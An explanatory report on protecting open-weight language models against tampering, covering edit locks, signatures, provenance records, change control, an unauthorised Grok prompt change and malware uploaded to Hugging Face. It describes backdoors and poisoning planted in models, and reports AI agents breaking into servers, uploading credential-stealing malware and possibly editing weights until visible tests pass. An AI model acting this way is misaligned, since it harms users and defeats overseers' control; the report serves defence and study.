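*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) also controls use, in language models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The user puts a secret key in front of each request. If the key is missing, software scrambles the model's internal numbers just before the output stage and returns a refusal. With the key, the model summarized text about as well as the original but was modestly worse at predicting ordinary text. The system depends partly on software that runs alongside the weights, so it is better suited to a model whose operator controls that software than to one that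 anyone can download.

So no one has measured how much conditional editability would reduce accuracy or make fine-tuning harder. TAR's loss of 27 points on MMLU-Pro shows that resistance can greatly reduce accuracy, but SpecDef's much smaller effect shows that it doesn't have to.

It is also unclear how the key could work. When someone changes a number in a file on their own computer, no program has to check for permission. The key would therefore have to be information that makes harmless edits easy to find, and those edits would have to be very hard to find without it. Training this property into a model may be difficult because, as Sakamoto and colleagues point out, the developer would be using training to find weights that resist training, and the attacker can calculate the same gradients. They tried a simplified version on a small network that recognised handwritten digits, with 29 lock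 strengths and three training speeds. None of the runs produced a strongly locked network that still behaved like the original, even though such networks exist.

Updates could weaken a key as well. Each time the developer published an authorised edit, anyone could subtract the old weights from the new ones and get an example of a change that did no damage. After enough updates, these examples might reveal how to make more such changes.

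### What a lock can't prevent

Someone who holds all of a model's weights can always keep changing them. A lock can make this slower or more expensive but cannot prevent it. Sakamoto and colleagues exclude from their definition any attacker with the resources to train an equivalent model from scratch or to train one to imitate the locked model's answers, because no lock can stop either. They also note that one person who recovers an unlocked copy can share it with everyone else. The lock then no longer hinders later attackers but still burdens honest firms that keep using the official version.

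Raising everyone's costs by the same multiple also hurts some users more than others. Suppose a lock makes all fine-tuning 20 times as expensive. An attack that used to cost $50 now costs $1,000, which many attackers could still afford. A regional hospital that had planned to spend $20,000 adapting the model to its own records would have to spend $400,000, and would probably give up.

The lock also protects only the model it was built into. Someone who wants to give journalists a slanted news summariser can edit a different model, or an older version without the lock, and upload it under a name close to the well-known one. The result would pass general tests, because nothing in it reacts badly to editing. The lock on the genuine model doesn't help a journalist who never checks where the file came from. A lock on the weights also wouldn't stop a malicious chat template.

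Conditional editability would help most against an intermediary who alters a locked model and passes it off as the original. Even then, the recipient would have to test the copy and know how well the original performs. Comparing checksums takes less effort and also detects changes that do no damage. The lock would add protection beyond a checksum only when the recipient expects the file to differ from the original, as with a specialised version from another firm. But the lock would also prevent that firm from making an honest specialised version unless it had a key.

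### Who holds the key?

Suppose a developer goes out of business, and a hospital later finds that its locked model has started repeating itself endlessly on a new kind of record. Astra repaired this sort of fault in Qwen, but editing the locked model without its key would damage it. The key may have been lost, or it may belong to whoever bought the developer's assets, and that buyer may not want to support an old product.

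The developer could leave the key with an independent body that releases it if the developer closes. That body would have to decide who counts as a legitimate repairer, and it would hold a key that attackers want. Alternatively, the developer could publish the key when it stops supporting the model. Anyone could then repair or tamper with the model, including the copies still running in hospitals.

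A developer that is still in business may also refuse to fix a fault, either because it considers the fault too rare to be worth fixing or because it caused the fault on purpose. If a supplier has planted a backdoor in the bank's model and locked the model, the lock also protects the backdoor, because using Patcher or BackFlush to remove it without the key might ruin the model. A private key gives control over editing to whoever holds it, which is good only if the holder is more trustworthy than the people who are locked out.

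Giving the key to more organisations would make it easier to get a repair when the developer refuses, but each extra holder could leak it. A developer can't change the lock on copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a single leak would leave all those copies permanently open to tampering.

### Independent research and local adaptation

Outside researchers often need to change a model to study it. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as an example of how open weights let independent researchers do safety work on systems close to the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering training data and audits with full access to the weights the two most important ways to manage the risks of open-weight models. The auditors fine-tune the model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

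A lock could make these audits misleading. If an auditor can't afford to break it, the model may look safe even though a richer attacker could make it dangerous. The developer could give auditors an unlocked copy, but then they would need permission from the firm they were checking. DLR-Lock restricts auditors less than AdaLoc does, because anyone can still run and inspect the model, and only training becomes more expensive.

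Local adaptation raises a similar problem. A clinic might want to train a model on notes written in a language the developer has largely ignored. The developer could fine-tune the unlocked weights for the clinic, which would keep the lock intact and spare the clinic the extra cost. But the clinic would have to send the developer its patients' notes, and avoiding that is often the reason for choosing an open-weight model.

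## What can signatures and change records prove?

A clinic that trains its own copy of an open-weight model can keep its patients' notes private. But a hospital that later wants to use the clinic's version has to rely on the clinic's account of what changed. Signatures and change records would give the hospital something to check, because they document the model's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people have done to it. They don't stop anyone from editing a model, so the clinic can train its copy without a key or the developer's permission.

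### Checksums, signatures and public logs

SHA-256, a common checksum, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same checksum. The hospital can check a 15-gigabyte download by comparing 64 characters. The check only works if the expected checksum is genuine. If it came from the same web page as the file, an intruder who replaced the file could have replaced the checksum too.

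Digital signatures reduce this problem. The developer signs the checksum with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't sign a replacement file. The hospital still has to know which public key belongs to the developer, so it may rely on a certificate, a statement from a trusted organisation that links a key to a name.

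With Sigstore, a free signing system for software, developers don't have to guard a private key for years. The developer logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account and expires within minutes. Sigstore also adds the signature to a public log. Altering or removing an old entry would change the checksum of the whole log, which outsiders may already have saved. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the log and the signed bundle together let anyone verify a file. A developer can also watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

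People can sign statements as well as files. A signed statement about how a model was made, called an attestation, might name the base model, the training data and the software. The signature proves who made the statement, but the statement may be false. The clinic could sign a claim that it trained on 40,000 notes when it used 400.

### Signing a whole model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, leads an effort to apply these methods to AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its signing software in April. According to OpenSSF, the software handles models of any format or size, and developers can sign with Sigstore, a certificate or an ordinary pair of keys. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the software calculates a checksum for every file in the model's folder and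 lists the checksums in a manifest. The signature covers the manifest, so a change to any listed file will show up.

A signature on the weights alone would not detect the malicious chat template described earlier. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign only some of a model's files and leave out templates and configuration. Signing every file and checking the signatures when the model runs closes this gap, but the paper reports that developers rarely do this on open model hubs.

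OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, and Google's Kaggle have integrated the OpenSSF format. NVIDIA signs its NGC models, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Red Hat ships a tool that can check a model automatically before it starts, but only if an administrator has marked the application for checking. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the signing software "alpha", meaning an early version. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models, so it is hard to say how many users these measures protect.

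Many people also run a copy with rounded weights, often made by a third party, instead of the file the developer signed. The rounded copy has a new checksum, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem the "verifiability gap". The developer could sign its own rounded copies, or whoever did the rounding could publish the exact software and settings so that others could repeat the process on the signed original and compare checksums.

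### AI bills of materials

A signature identifies a file but doesn't show what went into it. Manufacturers list a product's parts in a bill of materials, and software firms do the same, mostly in two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that these formats need extensions for AI because they don't fully cover datasets and models. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every model a firm deploys have an AI bill of materials that includes its training data sources, fine-tuning history and modification records. An edit to an insurer's address would then get its own entry.

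According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), both formats now have fields for AI, but few organisations use them because awareness is limited, the tools are immature and the lists have to be kept current by hand. It cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials. Upkeep is a particular problem for edited models, because each edit leaves the list describing an earlier version of the model until someone updates it.

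These records can also include information that a checksum doesn't, such as why someone made a change and who approved it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems, some of them for medical AI, that link datasets, processing steps, models and human approvals in records that auditors can search. An auditor could look for edits released without approval, for example. The results depend on accurate and complete entries, and someone who plants a backdoor is unlikely to record it.

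### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA issued a joint paper for businesses that use open-weight models, announced on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). The paper sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. It tells firms to "establish provenance before behavior" by using signatures to confirm that they have the file the publisher released (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*). If a model has no signature, the firm should record its integrity as an open risk.

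Microsoft and NVIDIA point out that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on tasks, so good test scores are poor evidence that a file is the original. A firm that can't identify its file also can't rely on anyone else's tests, because the testers may have used a different file.

Help Net Security also describes an experiment in which ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. If someone passed this model off as Alibaba's, comparing it with a signed original would reveal the change. But if the uploader presented it as a new coding version of Qwen and signed it, the signature would be valid. The firm deploying it would still have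 to test its behaviour, and according to the guidance, checks before deployment can't remove every problem.

Recording an unsigned model as an open risk is much milder than banning it. Many specialised models come from small teams that may never have heard of model signing, and a ban would deprive firms of those models without showing that any of them was harmful. The record is useful only if someone decides what the firm will do about each open risk. A follow-up in December 2026 focused on model behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing models and reducing the weaknesses found.

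### How to sign an edit

Suppose the developer of GPT-J signs the original model and later uses ROME to correct the insurer's address. The edit changes the checksum, so the old signature no longer matches. The developer has to sign the new version and can include the old version's checksum in the new record so that users can trace the new version back to the original.

The record can also contain the edit itself. ROME changes one matrix in GPT-J, with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 67.1 million weights. The edit can change every weight in the matrix, but the change is a column multiplied by a row, so the developer only has to publish the 4,096 numbers in the column and the 16,384 in the row. At two bytes per number, these take up about 41 kilobytes, compared with 134 megabytes for the whole matrix.

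The signed record would contain the checksums of the old and new versions, the name of the matrix, the column and the row, and the rules for rounding. A hospital that already has the signed original could then check the new release in three steps:

1. Verify the signatures on the original and on the record, and check that the original has the checksum given in the record.
2. Multiply the column by the row, add the result to the named matrix, and round as the record specifies.
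3. Save the model in the same file format, calculate its checksum, and compare it with that of the new release.

The rounding rules matter because computers store each weight with limited precision. Suppose a format keeps two decimal places and the edit changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.5063. A program that rounds to the nearest value stores 0.51, while one that drops the extra digits stores 0.50. One such difference among 67.1 million weights would change the checksum, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the developer had made some other change.

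If the checksums match, the hospital knows, without having to trust the developer, that the new release is the original plus the published change and nothing else. It could also check this by downloading and comparing both versions, but the change record is a much smaller download and lets the hospital build the new version itself.

The match doesn't show that the edit is harmless. A backdoor made with the same formula would fit into the same 20,480 numbers and pass the same check. Astra's backdoor in the news model would pass a similar check. It changed 119,300 weights, so a list of their positions and new values would be about 0.7 megabytes, and anyone could confirm that the list was complete. But the list would not show what the trigger is or what it does.

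A published edit gives reviewers a starting point. They can estimate the edit's key from the row, as they could by subtracting the old weights from the new. If the developer says it corrected an insurer's address but the key matches a phrase from loan applications, something is wrong. They can also concentrate their tests on subjects with similar keys, where side effects are most likely.

Larger edits save less space. A batch of MEMIT edits generally needs one column and one row per fact for every layer it changes. For a matrix of this size, a batch of 3,277 facts would need more numbers than the matrix contains.

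Publishing a record of an edit can also work against the edit's purpose. If a developer edits a model to remove someone's telephone number, the entry may point attackers to that person. They could also work this out by comparing the original and edited models, so the record mostly saves them effort. Withdrawing the original model would protect the number better, but people who didn't already have a copy could no longer check the edit.

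### Why fine-tuning is harder to verify

The clinic's claim that it trained on 40,000 patient notes is much harder to check than a ROME edit. Someone would have to repeat the training and get the same weights. That requires the notes, which the clinic can't share, and the same example order, random numbers, software and type of processor.

Even with all of this, the results may differ slightly. Processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can make the order change the sum. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. These small differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Youssef and colleagues say that checking whether an update came from the claimed data and training procedure is a critical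 step, and that hosting platforms don't do it.

The clinic could let others check part of its claim by training a LoRA adapter and publishing it separately. Anyone could then merge the adapter into the signed original and confirm that the result matched the clinic's release. This would show exactly what the clinic added, but not that the adapter was trained on patient notes.

Researchers working on proof of training are trying to fill this gap. Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 proposal by Jia and colleagues, in which the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and records which examples it used between them. A checker repeats a few stretches of the training and tests whether each one ends close to the next saved version. Rounding causes small differences that the checker has to accept, and someone cheating might be able to hide something within that margin. The checker also needs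 access to the data.

Other work that Casper and colleagues cite uses cryptography to prove where a model came from while keeping the training private. In principle, the clinic could prove that it had followed the stated procedure without showing anyone its notes. But such proofs generally take far more computing power than the training itself, which makes them hard to use for large models. An independent company could instead run the training and sign a record of it, which would take less computing power, but the clinic would have to trust that company with its notes. *AIBoMGen* observes that most mainstream training platforms prioritize ease of use and flexibility over making training verifiable.

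Even a perfect proof would show only that certain examples produced certain weights. If the data included ten poisoned examples like those in Paxton-Fear's attack, the proof would still be valid. If the data were also kept private, no outsider could look for the poisoned examples.

### Tracing which model another descends from

When a record is missing or false, researchers can look for evidence of descent in the models themselves. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model's weights tend to stay close to those of its base. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use such evidence to determine whether two models were trained independently.

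Cisco's *models dont have passports* examines whether these links remain detectable after another company trains a model further and releases it under a new name. It studies NVIDIA's Nemotron models and Alibaba's Qwen models, which are a good test case because NVIDIA's public documents name Qwen as the base of some Nemotron models but not others, so the researchers can check their results against known answers. One of their methods compares weights. The other compares behaviour, which could be useful when a provider keeps its files private.

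A determined person can hide a model's origins. Suppose part of a network calculates 3a + 5b from two internal values, a and b. Swapping the two values along with their weights gives 5b + 3a, which has the same result but changes where the numbers are stored in the file. A test that simply compares positions would then find less similarity, although a better test could try to match up the internal values first. The UK AI Security Institute says people can, with some effort, get around both tracing and the watermarks that some developers add, but it still considers both useful, much like fingerprints in a criminal investigation. It thinks the main obstacle to adoption is building them into the platforms that distribute models.

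Tracing can correct a false claim about a model's base, but it won't show whether a change to that base was harmful. It may be most useful after someone finds a backdoor in a popular model and needs to know which other models inherited it. Tse and colleagues mention proposals for a searchable atlas of public models and their relationships, which would make those models easier to find.

### How signatures fail

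The signer may be the attacker. If the bank's supplier plants the loan backdoor and then signs the model, every signature check will pass. The signature still has some value, because the supplier would struggle to claim later that somebody else altered the file.

An honest developer can also unknowingly sign a compromised model. An employee may have changed the weights, or the training data may have contained poisoned examples. Every later record then builds on the compromised model. In the insurer example, the hospital's check would confirm that the new release matched the original except for the new address, even though both contained the backdoor.

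Someone who steals a private key can sign anything in its owner's name. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system that keeps weights encrypted until a computer proves that it meets the developer's conditions, and notes that a signature can be valid even if an attacker made it with a key extracted from the hardware. Sigstore reduces the risk of key theft by using temporary keys, but an attacker who takes over a developer's account can still sign as that developer. The public log would contain the forged signature, so the developer could discover it and warn users. The log's dates would also help separate earlier signatures from suspect ones.

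Warning users doesn't remove the bad copies. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that withdrawing a model may be difficult once people have stored it, deployed it or fine-tuned it into other models. The fine-tuned models have different checksums, so a list of bad checksums wouldn't identify them.

Signatures also don't protect people who don't check them, or who check them against the wrong identity. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires users to enter the expected signer's identity. If a journalist copies that identity from the download page of a lookalike model, the check will succeed, because the attacker did sign the file. The journalist has to learn from another source who should have signed it.

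Software could do this by refusing to load any model that wasn't signed by someone on an approved list. Whoever wrote the list would decide whose edits users could run. If the list included only the original developers, the software would reject the clinic's version, even if the clinic had signed and documented it honestly.

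## How should an organisation control edits to a model it runs?

A hospital that accepts only models signed by approved signers is still vulnerable to its own staff. An engineer who can change the weights and sign the result can plant a backdoor in the hospital's assistant, and the edited model will pass every signature check. To reduce this risk, the hospital needs change control, meaning rules about who may propose an edit, who makes it, who approves it and how to undo it.

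### The insider

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider insiders moderately likely to attempt secret changes to advanced models. The threat of prosecution deters some employees, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court ruling on whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

Senior managers pose a particular risk because they can often override security controls, explain away unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review them. Engineers have less authority but work directly with the weights and training data. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" rules for access to the training pipeline, under which the system checks every request, including those from executives.

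Banerjee and Aarne worry most about poisoned training data. They give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because these leave obvious signs, such as many weights set to zero or a sudden rise in errors. Crude sabotage would leave those signs, but an insider's backdoor might not, since Astra's backdoor barely changed the news model's accuracy. An organisation can still catch an edit like this by regularly comparing the checksum of the model in use with that of the version it approved. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums as a defence against someone replacing the whole model with a poisoned one.

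A checksum won't help if an insider gets a bad edit approved. Getting approval may be easiest with fine-tuning, because reviewers can read the training examples and still miss the problem. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

### The change to Grok's prompt

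In May 2025 someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, not the weights, of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa even when users had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

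xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and it said that someone had circumvented it. The company reversed the change and promised new checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It also began publishing Grok's prompts. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, which suggests that the review was fairly easy to avoid.

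Users noticed quickly because Grok raised the subject in so many conversations. They would probably have taken much longer to notice an instruction that applied only when a rare phrase appeared. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders spot a change like the one in May, provided xAI runs the prompts it publishes, but wouldn't reveal an edit to the weights.

### What the guidance covers

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The current version of the standard is EN 304 223 V2.1.1, from December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Both the code and the standard use "shall"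 for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

The ETSI standard also lists version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) as background reading. It cites the framework only under the principle on making staff aware of threats, and an organisation can meet the standard without following the framework.

The US research organisation RAND (2024) goes into more detail in *Securing AI Model Weights*, but its report is about theft. It sets out five security levels and addresses insiders only from the third level up. The report excludes integrity, meaning protection against unauthorised changes, and Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for it.

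Some of RAND's measures do nothing against tampering. For example, RAND suggests letting authorised staff run code on the server that holds the weights while limiting the data that leaves it to, say, 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. But the limit doesn't apply to data going in, and a complete ROME edit to GPT-J is only about 41 kilobytes.

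Other measures help against both theft and tampering. RAND recommends limiting how many people can access the weights, although the experts it interviewed disagreed about how low the number should be. It also recommends keeping a protected reference copy of security software, called a "gold image", and frequently checking the software in use against it. RAND notes that an organisation could extend this check to cover the integrity of the whole system. For a hospital, that would mean checking the weights, chat template and system prompt as well.

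The UK and ETSI documents deal with integrity more directly, through version control, testing and recovery. Their provision on protecting confidential weights mainly concerns theft. Neither document requires a second person to approve an edit. An organisation would have to take that rule from RAND, which calls for at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code, and from the UK data-protection regulator, the ICO. *Information security and integrity*, published by the ICO, calls for at least one code reviewer who didn't write the code. The organisation would have to extend both rules from code to weights and prompts.

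Combined, these sources give the following procedure:

| Step | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Any employee can report a fault | UK government recommends encouraging staff to report security risks |
| Editing | An engineer works on a separate copy, with no more access than the job needs | ETSI requires separate environments for tuning |
| Testing | The edited model passes security tests before release | ETSI requires tests before release and recommends a new round after major updates |
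| Approval | At least two people approve, and one of them did not make the edit | RAND and ICO, for code |
| Notice | The operator tells users before the update | ETSI requires it |
| Staged release | Some users try the new version first | ETSI recommends that developers offer previews |
| Logging | Staff can add entries to the log but can't alter them | ETSI requires logs, and RAND adds the ban on alterations |
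| Rollback | The operator can restore a version known to work | ETSI recommends it |

An organisation could meet every ETSI requirement and still let an engineer edit, test and release a model alone, with no earlier version to go back to. Organisations that already follow the standard should therefore add the second approval and treat rollback as compulsory.

The rule about separate copies also needs enforcing. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops. An organisation's logs may not record edits made on those laptops.

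### Correcting a dose in one day

Suppose a hospital runs its own copy of an open-weight model to answer doctors' questions. At 9 a.m. a pharmacist notices that the model gives the maximum daily dose of a drug as 40 milligrams, although national guidance lowered it to 20 milligrams three weeks ago. Doctors ask about this dose roughly five times an hour.

The hospital first stops the wrong answers. By 9:15 the duty manager has switched on a rule in the surrounding software that withholds any answer mentioning the drug and instead shows the current page from the hospital's list of doses. The rule leaves the weights unchanged, but it also withholds correct answers about the drug's side effects, so the hospital doesn't want to keep it for long. Connecting the assistant to the dose list for every drug would be a better permanent solution but would take more than a day.

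An engineer then edits a copy of the current model, version 14, to make version 15. The engineer tests the fix itself by asking for the dose in 40 ways, using brand names, abbreviations and descriptions of patients. All 40 answers must be right. At ROME's success rate on GPT2-XL, only about 35 would be right, so the first attempt may well fail.

The hospital should test related questions, both those whose answers should change and those whose answers should stay the same. If a nurse asks how many 10-milligram tablets a patient can take in a day, the answer should fall from four to two. The model could easily get this wrong, because edited facts often don't carry over to questions that take more than one step. An edit can also disturb answers that should stay the same, such as the doses of similar drugs. A pharmacist should therefore read every answer that differs between the two versions.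 If version 15 states the right limit but still recommends four tablets, the hospital should reject it and keep withholding answers about the drug.

To test unrelated behaviour, the engineer draws 299 questions at random from the past month's logs and runs them through both versions with randomness turned off. If no answer gets worse, the hospital can be 95% confident that the edit harms fewer than 1% of such questions. The engineer should also check that the assistant still refuses requests it should refuse, especially if the correction involved fine-tuning, which can weaken safeguards even when the training examples are harmless.

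None of these tests is likely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger, so the hospital also needs the second approval. Another engineer rebuilds version 15 from version 14 and the recorded edit, then compares checksums to confirm that nothing else has changed. This engineer runs tests that the first one hasn't seen, while the pharmacist checks the new dose against the guidance. The release system should accept the file only when both have approved it. This prevents the first engineer from adding another change after the tests, but a backdoor could still get through if it was hidden in the recorded edit or if both engineers had agreed to plant it.

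Before the release, the hospital saves version 14 with its settings, chat template and system prompt, and checks that it can load them again. Version 14 gives the wrong dose, so if the hospital has to roll back, it must turn the rule withholding answers about the drug back on at the same time.

At 2 p.m., after telling staff about the update, the hospital gives version 15 to the pharmacy and one ward. Everyone else keeps version 14 and the rule. A ward with 5% of the traffic would ask about this dose only once every four hours, so this stage is useful for finding general faults, such as garbled answers, but provides little evidence about the correction. If nothing goes wrong, the whole hospital has version 15 by 6 p.m.

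The log should show who requested, made and approved the edit, the test results, and the release times. It should also record which version produced each answer. Assuming ten busy hours a day, the assistant may have given the old dose about 1,050 times in three weeks, and correcting the model doesn't change prescriptions doctors have already written. With the log, the hospital can find those answers and check on the patients.

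### Is the delay worth it?

The tests and approvals took five hours. Without the rule withholding answers, doctors would have received about 25 more wrong doses in that time.

Releasing an untested edit at 9 a.m. could have been worse than testing it first. Suppose doctors ask 400 other dose questions an hour and a faulty edit makes 1% of the answers wrong. If nobody notices for three days, each with ten busy hours, the fault produces 120 wrong answers. On these figures, skipping the tests produces more wrong answers on average than running them if the chance of such a fault is above about 21%. This comparison treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. The case for acting quickly is stronger if the drug is unusually dangerous at twice the proper dose.

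Withholding the answers leaves little reason to skip the tests, because waiting then produces almost no wrong doses. The main drawback is that about 25 doctors have to read a page from the dose list.

### Emergency edits

Some faults are harder to contain. The assistant might start giving wrong answers about many drugs at once, at night, when only one engineer is on duty. Under RAND's third level, that engineer can't make an immediate change. Every sensitive action needs a security review, which RAND accepts may cause a significant delay, and nobody may bypass the second approval, even through a "force submit" feature.

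A practical compromise is to let one person make changes that only reduce what the model does or restore a version the hospital has already approved. The engineer could withhold answers, return to version 14 or turn the assistant off. Anything new in the weights or the system prompt would still need two people. If xAI had enforced this rule, no one acting alone could have changed Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m.

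An insider could also misuse the emergency powers, for instance by restoring an old version with a known weakness, so the system should alert somebody else at once, and a second person should review the action the next morning. The hospital can shorten the wait for a proper edit by keeping a second approver on call. RAND already expects organisations at its second level to have qualified security staff available around the clock. If the assistant counts as a medical device, the hospital may also need a regulator's permission or a change plan approved in advance.

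### Edits by AI agents

The hospital could ask an AI agent to make the edit. The fee would probably be small, but the edit might not be ready the same day, since Astra took more than 20 hours to repair Qwen.

An agent that edits the model should have its own account, so that the log shows which changes it made, and should be able to change only the test copy. ETSI requires operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The agent shouldn't see all the tests, because it may keep changing weights until the visible ones pass. A person should give final approval, because a second copy of the agent may make the same mistakes.

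Banerjee and Aarne also consider agents that tamper on their own initiative, for example by interfering with the training of a successor. They thought the models of the time probably couldn't do this. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face's servers, which makes that judgement less reassuring, although breaking into servers is different from secretly altering a model. Limiting an agent's access helps whether it makes a mistake, follows a malicious employee's instructions or pursues a goal of its own.

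Agents could also propose edits faster than people can review them. If an agent proposes 20 edits a day and each takes an hour to review, the hospital needs two and a half full-time reviewers. With fewer, it has to limit the number of edits, or people will start approving changes they haven't read.

### Organisations with few staff

A small clinic may have only one engineer, who can't independently review their own edits. The UK government wrote an implementation guide for its Code with small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind. RAND advises smaller organisations to rely on large, trusted security platforms instead of building their own.

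The clinic could use a standard software platform that blocks each change until a second person approves it. That person could be a pharmacist, who can check the dose and the test results but can't inspect the weights. This would stop the engineer from releasing an edit secretly, though the pharmacist would be unlikely to notice a backdoor. The clinic could pay its supplier for a technical review or share reviewers with a neighbouring clinic, but an urgent correction might then have to wait for an outside reviewer.

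The clinic could also use a model that a larger company hosts. The company may have enough staff to separate the work properly, but its employees become the insiders, and the clinic can't inspect their edits. ETSI requires operators to investigate outside providers before relying on them, and to run their own evaluations of the models they plan to use. If the model gave a wrong dose, the clinic would also have to wait for the company to correct it, unless the clinic could withhold the answer itself.

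If none of these options is available, the clinic should avoid editing weights and keep its doses in a database that the pharmacist can check. It should also save the last approved version of the model somewhere the engineer can't change it, and send its logs to an outside service. These steps wouldn't prevent a determined engineer from tampering with the running model, but they would give investigators evidence and the clinic a version to restore.

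## What should sites that distribute models check?

A small clinic that follows all of this advice still has to download its model, often from Hugging Face. More than 18 million people share over 3 million models there, according to NVIDIA figures in International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. Checks by the platform can protect people who would never examine a model themselves, including patients who don't know the clinic uses one.

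### From the developer to the user

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model, and a hobbyist fine-tunes it on medical text and uploads the result. Someone else merges it with a model that is good at summarising, for example by averaging the two sets of weights. Another person rounds the merged weights to make the model smaller and saves it as a GGUF file, a common format for running models on personal computers. A clinic installs that file and may never have heard of the people who made the earlier versions.

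Any of these people could add something harmful, and the developer's signature covers none of their versions.

Merging models can weaken an earlier edit. In the two-dimensional example of a ROME edit, averaging the edited matrix with the original gives the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). The averaged matrix sends the key (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), only halfway to the new value, so a backdoor in one parent may or may not work in the merged model. An attacker who alters a model early can reach everyone who builds on it but has less control over what they receive, while one who makes the final compressed copy reaches fewer people but knows exactly what they will run.

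### Who is exposed

Youssef and colleagues divide the people whom a malicious edit could affect into four groups and rate each one:

| Group | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators, who build models from scratch | Low | High | High |
| Fine-tuners, who adapt models to a field | Low | High | Medium |
| Direct users, who run models that others made | Medium | High | Medium |
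| Indirect users, who read or use a model's output | High | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Every group gets "high" for likelihood, so that column doesn't help a platform decide whom to protect first. The low vulnerability rating for fine-tuners also looks optimistic. Youssef and colleagues argue that fine-tuners have technical skill and know which models to trust, but a skilled fine-tuner can still miss a backdoor in the model they start from, and BadEdit's backdoors largely survived fine-tuning. The high rating for indirect users is easier to accept, because someone reading a news summary can't check the model if they don't know that a model wrote it.

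### Malware in model repositories

In May 2026 an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the security firm HiddenLayer's account of its own discovery, reports that the uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows the script fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that did this was named as if it verified a checksum.

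The repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", so the number of victims is unknown. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. Another account offered six models with nearly the same script, under names such as "Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF" that made them look like ordinary merged and compressed copies.

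ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises a report by the security firm JFrog, describes an attack on 24 November. An AI agent uploaded a supposedly fine-tuned Llama model that was really a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds later the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's access keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a model with no weights. Its configuration file pointed to Python code in the repository, which would run if the user had switched on a setting that allows this. Hugging Face showed no warning for the second model, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

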